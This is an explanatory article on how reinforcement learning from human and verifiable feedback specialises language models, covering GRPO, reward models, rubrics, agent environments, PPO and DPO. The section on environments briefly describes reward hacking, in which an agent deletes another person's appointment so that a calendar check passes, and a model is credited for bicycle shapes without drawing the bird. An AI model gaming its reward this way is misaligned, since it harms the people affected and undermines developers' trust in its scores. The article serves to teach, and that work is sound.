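# How reinforcement learning from feedback specialises language models

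## What feedback training is and what it means for a model to specialise

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. Developers build it in stages. The first and longest stage, pretraining, adjusts the model until it predicts well which token comes next in an enormous body of text. All later training is called post-training. In a late part of post-training, the model generates its own answers instead of imitating text that developers supply. A person or a program scores the answers, and the training software makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), and the scores are the feedback. The choice of which tasks to set and what to score can favour some of the model's skills over others.

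A model fresh from pretraining, known as a base model, already has many abilities. The internet contains worked sums, letters in French and Python programs, and a model has to pick up some arithmetic, French and Python to predict such text well. But a base model has no steady tendency to be useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Given a question, a base model may continue with four more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

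Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this gap by training the model to imitate example answers written by people or another model. Ouyang's team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the team applied RL on 31,000 prompts without human answers, using the second model's predictions as the score. Even with so little data, the contractors preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, also called weights) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training.

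### One step of reinforcement learning

In RL, the *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one of them, so the same prompt can yield a different answer each time. A *rollout* is one complete answer drawn in this way or, for a model that operates a computer, one complete sequence of actions. The *reward* is the numerical score a rollout receives. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems, formally describes each token as an action whose only effect is to add that token to the text so far.

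A model might be trained on the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" with a checking program that holds the answer, 408. The training software draws sixteen rollouts, the number per question that the Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In this example, four rollouts end in 408 and twelve end in wrong answers. One of the twelve makes a carrying error and ends in 398, and another turns 24 into 42 and ends in 714. The checker compares the last number in each rollout with 408 and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct rollouts score 0.75 above the average and the incorrect ones 0.25 below it. Comparing rollouts with their own group in this way is the idea behind GRPO, a widely used algorithm. The software then changes the weights very slightly, so that after this prompt the tokens of the four correct rollouts become more probable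 and those of the other twelve less probable. The next time the model is given the prompt, perhaps five rollouts in sixteen are correct.

The checker compares only the final number, so a rollout that made two mistakes and reached 408 by luck gets the same credit as a correct calculation. If all sixteen rollouts fail, or all sixteen succeed, they get equal credit and the step teaches the model nothing about this prompt. The model has to produce a correct answer by chance before training can favour it. The step also changes weights that the model uses for French and Python, so training on arithmetic can improve or worsen those skills too.

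DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by repeating the step 10,400 times, starting from a base model with no SFT. Each step used 32 questions and a total of 512 sampled answers, so the whole run used more than five million answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Developers first used RL on language models at scale to make chat assistants. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT by rewarding the answers people liked, using a technique that earlier researchers had developed on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2024 interest shifted to tasks with answers that a program can check. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and applied it to about 144,000 mathematics questions, but still used a learned model to score the answers. Later that year Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*,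 replaced the learned scorer with a simple check that rewards only verifiably correct answers, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 applied the method to a far larger model in January 2025. By mid-2026 it was, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the dominant way to build both reasoning models and agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). Developers now often run RL separately for each kind of work. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, list mathematics, software engineering, instruction following, creative writing and web search, each with its own set-up, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes independent runs for command-line work, software repair and general agent tasks.

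### What "specialised" can mean

*Feedback focus* means which tasks, and which qualities of an answer, the reward scores during post-training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the successor, DeepSeek-R1. This changed the feedback focus, although mathematics was still in the training set. The reasoning became easier to read, and performance fell slightly.

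A *specialist* is a model whose RL used tasks and rewards from a single domain. The term refers only to how the model was trained. People call a model *specialised* because of the results of its training, but they use the word for different results that need not occur together.

Researchers who say a model has specialised usually mean that it got better at the tasks it was trained on. There is little dispute that this happens. Ma and colleagues trained several specialists from one SFT model. The instruction-following specialist improved from 42.7% to 78.4% on IFBench, which tests whether answers obey stated constraints. The software specialist improved from 35.8% to 51.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in five domains on each of two models, and each specialist improved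 on its own domain's benchmarks, by 3 to 25 points.

A stronger claim is that the model got worse at something else, which does happen. In Wu and colleagues' smaller model, training on instruction following lowered the score on a test of calling software tools by 9.8 points, and the loss grew as training continued. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem in 2022, when their preference-trained models scored below GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They reduced the loss by mixing in updates on pretraining text. It is harder to tell whether a lower score means the skill is gone. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained one model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order, and then briefly trained it on mathematics again. Its mathematics score rose from 57.7 to 66.0. The skill returned so quickly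 that the model had probably not lost it, despite the lower benchmark score.

A model's profile can also change with almost no loss. In the last training stage of the largest Tülu 3 model, RL with verifiable rewards raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9 to 67.3. No other score in Lambert and colleagues' comparison moved by more than 1.6 points in either direction. Before this stage, the model trailed Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, Meta's own assistant built on the same base model, by almost seven points on MATH, and afterwards it was slightly ahead. Someone choosing between the two could fairly say that Tülu had become the better model at mathematics, but would be wrong to infer that it had done so by losing other skills. The comparison with a second model matters because scores on different benchmarks share no common scale. "Better at mathematics than at writing" therefore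 means little without another model, or an earlier version of the same one, for comparison.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how easily these meanings can be confused. DeepSeek describes the model's RL stage as "narrowly focused on reasoning tasks" and its performance in writing and open-domain question answering as limited. The model may write poorly only because it had never had the fine-tuning that teaches an assistant to write. Showing that RL made its writing worse would require a score from before RL.

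### Measuring gains, losses and coverage

Researchers measure the gain as accuracy on the trained domain, which is the share of problems of the same kind, kept out of training, that the model solves with one sampled answer each. Lambert and colleagues ran RL separately on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of instructions with checkable constraints. Test scores on the practised task rose in all three cases, but they found that this did not guarantee a higher average across all their tests.

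Training on one domain can also change a model's accuracy on others. A rise is called *transfer*, and a fall from what the model could do before is called *forgetting*. Both depend on how researchers define a domain. DeepSeekMath used questions from just two English benchmarks for RL and counted every other test as out of domain, so its "out-of-domain" gains include mathematics in Chinese and mathematics with the help of a programming tool. Those gains are real, but arguably still within the domain of mathematics. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) sorted command-line tasks into eight domains and found that RL on four of them did as well overall as RL on all eight, with no significant drop on the four left out. These domains are also related, since all eight involve working in a terminal. Feedback on a narrow set of tasks can therefore affect performance on a wider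 set, at least when the tasks are closely related.

Neither kind of accuracy distinguishes a problem that the model cannot solve from one that it solves rarely. For that, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to some problem is correct with probability $p$, then all $k$ answers fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

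$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes a programming problem that its model, Codex, solved with probability 0.005, or once in 200 attempts on average. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1-0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$. Across the paper's full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

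At $k=1$ the measure is ordinary accuracy, which reflects how reliably the model solves problems. At large $k$ it comes close to measuring *coverage*, the range of problems that the model can solve at all. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on some problem from 5% to 90%. Users will notice a large difference, but the score at $k=100$ will barely change, because the model already had a 99.4% chance of at least one success before RL. This is why the measure comes up in disputes about whether RL adds skills.

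In practice nobody knows $p$, and it is a mistake to estimate it from a few samples and put the estimate into the formula. The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ bends downwards, so errors in the estimate do not cancel and the result comes out too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ of answers, 200 in their case, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ includes at least one of these:

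$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Sampling settings also affect pass@k. For one of the models tested, the best degree of randomness for a single attempt was much lower than the best for a hundred, so any comparison of pass@k curves has to take these settings into account. Guessing is a worse problem, because a model can get a high pass@k without knowing the subject. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time.

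### How much is already there

There are two views of how much the choice of feedback determines what a model can do, given what it learned in pretraining. One is that RL mostly makes rare successes frequent. DeepSeekMath reported some evidence for this in 2024, when RL made the correct answer win more often in a majority vote over many samples but did not improve pass@k. If this holds generally, the choice of feedback determines which of the abilities acquired in pretraining a user can rely on. The other view is that RL can combine a model's separate skills into ones it did not have, in which case the choice of feedback matters much more.

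Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the state of the model when RL begins. To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but they solved none of 150 problems that required chains of both, even with 64 attempts per problem. After RL on such chains, two of the three models still solved none. When one of these two, Qwen3-1.7B, was first given 100 worked examples of chains, it solved 6% of the problems in a single attempt before RL and 45% after it.

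These are toy tasks, and the skills came from supervised training rather than pretraining. Gemma-3-1B was the exception among the three. It also began with no successes on the test problems, but RL took it to 48% without any worked examples. Qu found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which was apparently enough for RL to begin improving it.

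## Where the reward comes from and what each kind can score

Each of Qu's string puzzles has one right answer, so a short program can identify a correct attempt even if there is only one in 64. But *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended work, such as stories, advice and explanations, which has no answer key. To apply RL to such work, a developer needs another way to score it. RL then strengthens whatever raises that score, including habits the developer never meant to reward.

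A small programming request shows how far rewards can disagree. A user asks a model to "write a function that returns the median of a list". The median is the middle value once the list is in order or, if the list has an even number of values, the average of the two middle ones. Suppose the model produces three answers. The terse answer is correct code without a word of comment:

```python
def median(xs):
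    s, m = sorted(xs), len(xs) // 2
    return s[m] if len(s) % 2 else (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The explained answer opens with a friendly description of what a median is and works through an example, but its code always returns a single element from the middle, so it gives 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The long answer is 25 lines, and its code is correct and commented throughout. It returns a clear message for an empty list, which makes the other two answers crash.

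### Preference reward models

To build a preference reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a language model to output a single number $r$ for any answer, such that preferred answers get higher numbers. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

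$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and the higher-scoring answer's chance approaches 100% as the gap grows. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the choices people made get high probability.

Suppose most raters read the median functions without running them, and 80% prefer the explained answer to the terse one. This fits a score gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. If 60% prefer the long answer to the terse one, the gap between those two is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Only differences matter in the formula, so the terse answer can have a score of 0, the long one 0.41 and the explained one 1.39. These scores also predict that the explained answer should beat the long one with probability $\sigma(0.98) \approx 0.73$, even though nobody compared the two. The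 trained model can score millions of new answers without another human rating.

In an RL step, these three answers have an average reward of 0.60. The explained answer scores 0.79 above that average and the other two score below it, so the step makes the explained answer more likely, even though it is the only wrong one. This strengthens the habit of explaining things warmly and at length, which raters value and which may be a good habit for an assistant. But the raters missed the bug, and the reward model can learn about bugs only from them.

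A preference reward can therefore capture qualities that people recognise but can't easily define, such as tact, clarity or an understanding of what the user wanted. It is unreliable when raters can't judge an answer from a quick reading. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference-based reward models also tend to overfit to superficial features like length, formatting and the biases of particular annotators. Agreeing with the user can also win higher ratings. The formula hides disagreement between raters because it places every answer on one scale. If half the raters always prefer the explanation and the other half always prefer bare code, the two answers get equal scores, even though no rater is indifferent.

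### Verifiable rewards

With a verifiable reward, a program scores the rollout. The simplest kind is answer matching, in which the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored key, allowing for differences in form such as 0.5 for 1/2. This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but many problems lack an answer it can check. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) cites an analysis by Su and colleagues in which only 60.3% of mathematical problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. For complex questions from several subjects, the share was 45.4%.

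Proofs can't be scored by comparing final numbers, because they don't have one and the whole argument matters. Ball describes two ways to score them. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a trained model checks each one against explicit criteria, which is closer to using a rubric.

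The usual check for code is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones. Suppose the median task comes with five tests, three on lists of odd length and two on lists of even length, and the reward is 1 only if all five pass. The terse and long answers are correct and get 1, while the explained answer is wrong and gets 0. An RL step now makes the two correct answers more likely and the explained answer less likely, whereas training with the preference model made the explained answer more likely.

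The verdict depends entirely on the tests, though. Without the two even-length lists, all three answers would score 1 and the model would learn nothing from the step. If a test with an empty list were added to the original five, only the long answer would pass, and the correct three-line function would score 0, like the buggy one. A developer could instead use the fraction of tests passed as the reward, which would give the explained answer 0.6 on the original five for being partly right.

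Rewarding a model for passing unit tests strengthens its habit of computing the right result on inputs like those in the tests, but the tests don't measure how long or readable the code is. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complains that current coding models write bloated, copy-pasted and brittle code ("It works, but it is gross"). He suspects that RL included no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one. This is an outsider's guess about the training, but such code is what one would expect if passing tests earned most of the reward.

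A third kind of program inspects the state that a model's actions leave behind. If an agent's task is to book a meeting, the checker can look in the calendar for an event with the right people at the right time, however the agent created it. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), the agent submits a complete machine-learning program, which the environment runs in a sandbox. An evaluator hidden from the agent scores the result against private answers. The score can show how good the program is as well as whether it works. But a check on the final state covers only what its designer thought to inspect. An agent that deletes someone else's appointment to free up the hour will pass a test that checks only for the new meeting, and RL will reinforce the deletion, which is a case of reward hacking.

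### Rubrics and judge models

A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for a good answer. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. In RL, a judge model reads each answer, decides which criteria it meets and turns the verdicts into a reward. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as the weighted share of criteria met,

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

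where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y$ the answer, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Answer matching and unit tests are the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. In their experiments, a strong language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from, and sorted them into four classes. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall counted 0.9.

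A rubric for the median task might have one criterion of each class. The essential criterion is that the function is correct for lists of odd and even length, the important one is that it handles an empty list, and the optional one is that the answer explains the method. The pitfall is changing the order of the user's own list. All three answers avoid the pitfall. The terse answer earns 1.9 of 2.9 points, for a score of 0.66. The explained answer scores 0.41 and the long answer scores 1. The table gives each answer's reward, followed by its distance from the average of the three.

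| Answer | Preference model | Unit tests | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, correct | 0 (−0.60) | 1 (+0.33) | 0.66 (−0.03) |
| Explained, wrong for even lengths | 1.39 (+0.79) | 0 (−0.67) | 0.41 (−0.28) |
| Long, correct, handles empty list | 0.41 (−0.19) | 1 (+0.33) | 1.00 (+0.31) |

The rubric strengthens the habit of covering everything on the list, which is why the terse answer scores slightly below the average even though its code is correct. Longer answers have more room to satisfy criteria, so a rubric can favour length even when length isn't one of them. The scores also depend on the judge. If the judge only reads the code and misses the bug, the explained answer rises to 0.76 and overtakes the terse one.

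Gunjal and colleagues tested how much the criteria help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 clinical conversations from HealthBench, which has marking criteria written by physicians. When the judge simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, the trained model scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%. With a rubric written without a reference answer, the model scored 32.0%, and with a rubric based on one, it scored 35.9%. In these rubric runs, the judge saw all the criteria but gave one overall mark, which worked better in the main experiments than adding up fixed weights. Rubrics written by people did about as well as the best synthetic ones, at 34.8%.

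The reference answer and the checklist both help, and each gives about two thirds of the total gain on its own. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the test, so some of the improvement may be specific to how that model grades. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less exposed to this problem. Rubric training also beat training with the plain 1-to-10 judge there, by up to 7% relative, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

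For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still used programs and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced scalar preference reward models, which output only a number, with a generative reward model, a language model that uses a rubric to assess answers in words. This judge is the same network as the policy, and RL trains it both to answer and to judge. Training a judge with RL requires a way to score its verdicts, such as checking whether they match a human label.

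According to DeepSeek, this makes the scoring highly robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can use its own reasoning when it scores. DeepSeek's account of the method doesn't include a measured comparison with a scalar reward model. However, a model that judges its own work may approve its own mistakes. For example, if it has wrongly learned that the median is always the middle element, it can write that bug and then approve it. Labels from outside the model can correct such mistakes, but only where someone has supplied them.

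### Scoring the outcome or each step

All the rewards so far are outcome rewards, which give one score to a complete answer and can't show where a mistake is. When the median function gets a zero from the unit tests, the zero applies equally to its correct sorting, its correct treatment of odd lengths and the one line that is wrong. An outcome reward can also credit faulty reasoning, as when two slips in a sum cancel out and the answer still comes to 408. In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe such "spurious reasoning" as the motive for scoring the process too. Step rewards do this by giving a separate score to each sentence, line of reasoning or action.

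Step scores should help most when an answer is partly right. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, studied questions from Tencent's search engine that came with supporting documents. They give the example of someone who asks when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication, but the answer wrongly says Orwell wrote the book that year. A single low score doesn't show whether the error was in the document, the author's name or the date.

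The team trained an outcome model on scores for whole answers and a sentence model on labels for single sentences, then compared how well the two reward models found wrong sentences. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, the outcome model scored 0.26 and the sentence model 0.32. A third model, which first assessed whether the sentence matched the documents and then reasoned about whether it was true, scored 0.34. This test disadvantages the outcome model, which has to apply one score to every sentence of an answer. When the task was to pick the worst of several answers, the outcome and sentence models were closer, at 0.32 and 0.35. These scores are all low, so even the best model would often reward false sentences.

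Step labels are also expensive. The project needed one annotator to compare every sentence with the documents and another to check whether it was true, searching the web where necessary, and write down a reason. Running five unit tests is far cheaper, which helps explain why outcome rewards remain common in mathematics and code even though they are coarse.

### How environments define tasks and rewards

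An agent acts many times before it finishes, and each action changes what it sees next. Its training therefore needs an *environment*, the software in which it acts. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) defines an environment as a set of possible states, a set of actions and the rules by which actions change the state. A *task* adds a goal, in the form of a reward function and a choice of starting states. A developer can use one simulated calendar for many tasks, such as booking a meeting, finding a free hour or resolving a clash, by changing what is rewarded without changing the calendar software.

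OpenEnv, an open-source library, gives such environments a common interface, which its maintainers describe in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). The training program calls `reset()` to start an episode and `step()` to submit an action. Each step returns what the agent can now observe, a numerical reward and a flag that shows whether the episode is over. A third call, `state()`, returns information about the episode, which according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes the number of steps so far. The interface is the same for a word game and an office calendar, but whoever builds an environment still has to write its rules and scoring. In OpenEnv's version of Wordle, an action is a five-letter guess, the observation shows which letters are right, and the episode ends when the agent guesses the word or has used all six guesses.

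A mathematics question also fits this pattern. A sample environment in *MOLT* (2026), a paper on software for training agents, has a single step in which a function grades the model's text against the stored answer, returns the result as the reward and ends the episode. Longer tasks can have intermediate rewards for completing part of the work, or penalties for invalid actions.

The wording of a task affects which skill it exercises. The company Turing built a calendar environment on OpenEnv and found that agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions named the exact calendar identifiers, but only about 40% when the same tasks were given in ordinary language. These are test results, but in training, rewarding success on the first version would mostly teach an agent to call the calendar software correctly, while the second version would also require it to work out whose calendar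 the user means.

Scores inside environments can go wrong for mundane reasons. In one OpenEnv project, a model wrote code to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and checks on the image's structure gave it credit for bicycle-like shapes although it hadn't learned to draw the bird. The developers added a judge that looked at the picture, but its feedback gave the model too little useful signal to improve. In another project, Sergio Paniego, one of the maintainers, trained a model to paint watercolours with code. He found that a rendering timeout or an unavailable scorer produced a reward of zero, so the training software treated these failures as bad paintings. He changed the code to leave those attempts out of the group.

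Developers can also combine different kinds of reward in one environment. OpenEnv uses the word "rubric" for any reusable piece of scoring code, whether or not it involves a judge model. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the library, explains that developers previously wrote their own reward logic for each environment and had to copy and paste any part they wanted to reuse. The pieces Meta published in the library's code include weighted sums, judges, scores for a whole sequence of actions, and gates, which can withhold the reward until an answer meets some condition. A gate would suit the median task because it would stop the judge from rewarding a wrong function for its good prose. If answers that failed the unit tests got 0 and the rest got their rubric score, the explained answer would get 0, the terse one 0.66 and the long one 1.

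### The argument from cheap checking

A training run can need millions of scores, so one would expect the fastest progress on tasks where scores are accurate and easy to get. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, generalised this idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check.

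Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. When all five hold, a model can train for many steps and learn a lot from each. Writing the median function has the first four properties if the tests are thorough, but writing a pleasant explanation of it lacks the first, because people disagree about what is pleasant to read.

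Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, similarly argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again at will, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. Other skills have to come from imitation or from unreliable generalisation. Karpathy uses this to explain why models improve so unevenly, with mathematics and code well ahead of creative and strategic work.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. Wei observes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-verify benchmark tasks to compare with the solved ones. In the 2026 talk, Karpathy attributed uneven ability to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", because companies build more environments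 for code, which is worth more money. Karpathy also recalled that chess improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and attributed this to a large amount of chess data in pretraining, which doesn't involve rewards. Fast progress in coding could come from easy checking, heavy investment or both.

The main reply to the argument is that people can make a task easier to check, which Wei accepts. Once someone has written an answer key, a competition problem is trivial to mark. Similarly, once a physician has written a rubric for what a good answer to a medical question must contain, a judge model can check thousands of attempts against it. Karpathy said in the same talk that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that even for writing, a council of judge models might give something reasonable. On this view, the dispute is about whether the judge's score tracks quality closely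 enough to train on, which is Wei's fourth property.

Motwani and colleagues measured this for fiction. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small model that already follows instructions, and used a frozen copy of it as the judge, so the training used no stronger model or human ratings. The judge compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, such as the coherence of the plot, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The training added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half of the total weight. Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and original models, and they preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

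This is good evidence that RL can improve writing without an answer key, since people made the final judgement and had no part in the reward, but the comparison was only with a small starting model. The trained model still lost most of its contests with the larger Qwen3-14B, though its win rate, according to an automated judge, rose from 1.8% before training to 27.9%. The method also improved the HealthBench score by 14.6%, against 8.3% for a conventional rubric reward. Motwani and colleagues note that other teams already use rubric rewards to train agents for research planning and long research reports.

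Comparing answers in pairs takes many more checks than marking mathematics. Eight stories per prompt make 28 pairs, and judging each pair on 13 criteria, the number used for HealthBench, takes 364 comparisons. Eight answers to a mathematics question need only eight string matches. The benefit of comparing pairs varied with the subject. On HealthBench, scoring each answer separately did nearly as well, improving the result by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a medical criterion such as listing all the side effects of a treatment has a fairly definite answer, while "a clear plot structure" doesn't.

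A judge's score also loses accuracy as a model trains on it. When the team trained on a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but an outside judge's comparisons showed no consistent improvement in the stories. When they trained on one criterion alone, scores on that criterion kept rising, but the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

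## How the algorithms turn rewards into changed behaviour

A reward is one number for an answer that may contain thousands of tokens. The training algorithm has to turn it into small changes to billions of weights, and most algorithms in use do this with the same basic formula, the policy gradient. They differ mainly in how they determine whether a reward was higher than expected, and in how much they let one batch of answers change the model.

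### The policy gradient

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the formula, which for a language model reads

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_t$ is the token the model wrote at position $t$, and $c_t$ is its context, the prompt plus everything written before that token. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the token's probability, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the result was than expected, and $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is an average over all the sampled tokens. The software moves the weights a small step in the direction $\hat g$.

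A token therefore becomes more probable in that context if its advantage is positive, and less probable if its advantage is negative. Probabilities add up to 1, so the combined probability of the alternatives moves the other way. The size of the change also depends on how probable the token already was. A language model gives each possible token a raw score before converting the scores to probabilities, and the formula changes the sampled token's score in proportion to $\hat A_t(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current probability. With an advantage of 1, this quantity is 0.01 for a token that had a 99% chance and 0.8 for one that had a 20% chance. Most tokens in an answer are nearly certain and hardly change, so training acts mainly at the points where other tokens were also likely.

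### PPO

Sampling answers is slow, so developers want to make several updates from each batch. Schulman and colleagues found that repeating the plain update on the same data often changes the policy far too much. Their algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that wrote the answer, $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

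$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid c_t)}.$$

It then maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage earns nothing extra for rising above 0.12. If its advantage is negative, there is nothing to gain from pushing it below 0.08. The minimum keeps the full correction when an update has moved a token in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any limit −0.39.

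For a language model, one round of PPO goes as follows:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of every token.
2. A reward model or checking program scores each complete answer.
3. The software subtracts a penalty of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each token, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model from which RL started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.
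4. A second network, the value model, predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. The advantage is roughly the reward that followed minus this prediction.
5. The software makes several clipped updates to the policy and trains the value model to predict better.

The penalty in step 3, averaged over the model's own answers, is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but thousands of small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty grows with the total distance from the reference model, so raising $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour and limits how far it follows the new reward.

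The value model can in principle assign credit more finely than the reward. If it predicts 0.6 halfway through a sum and 0.1 just after a carrying error, the tokens containing the error get a negative advantage. But *DeepSeekMath* points out that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, which takes a lot of memory and computation, and that it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score.

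### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids both the value model and the sampling. It starts from people's choices between pairs of answers, collected before training. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, there is an exact formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss with no separate reward model:

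$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

For a prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. Training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, measured against the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it did as well as PPO-based training or better with almost no hyperparameter tuning. However, the pairs are fixed, so a model that develops a new bad behaviour during training gets no feedback on it.

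### GRPO and the eight-rollout example

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the sampling but drops the value model. For each prompt, the old policy writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$, which receive rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

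With an outcome reward, every token of the answer gets this same advantage. The algorithm then maximises the average over prompts of

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\right)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

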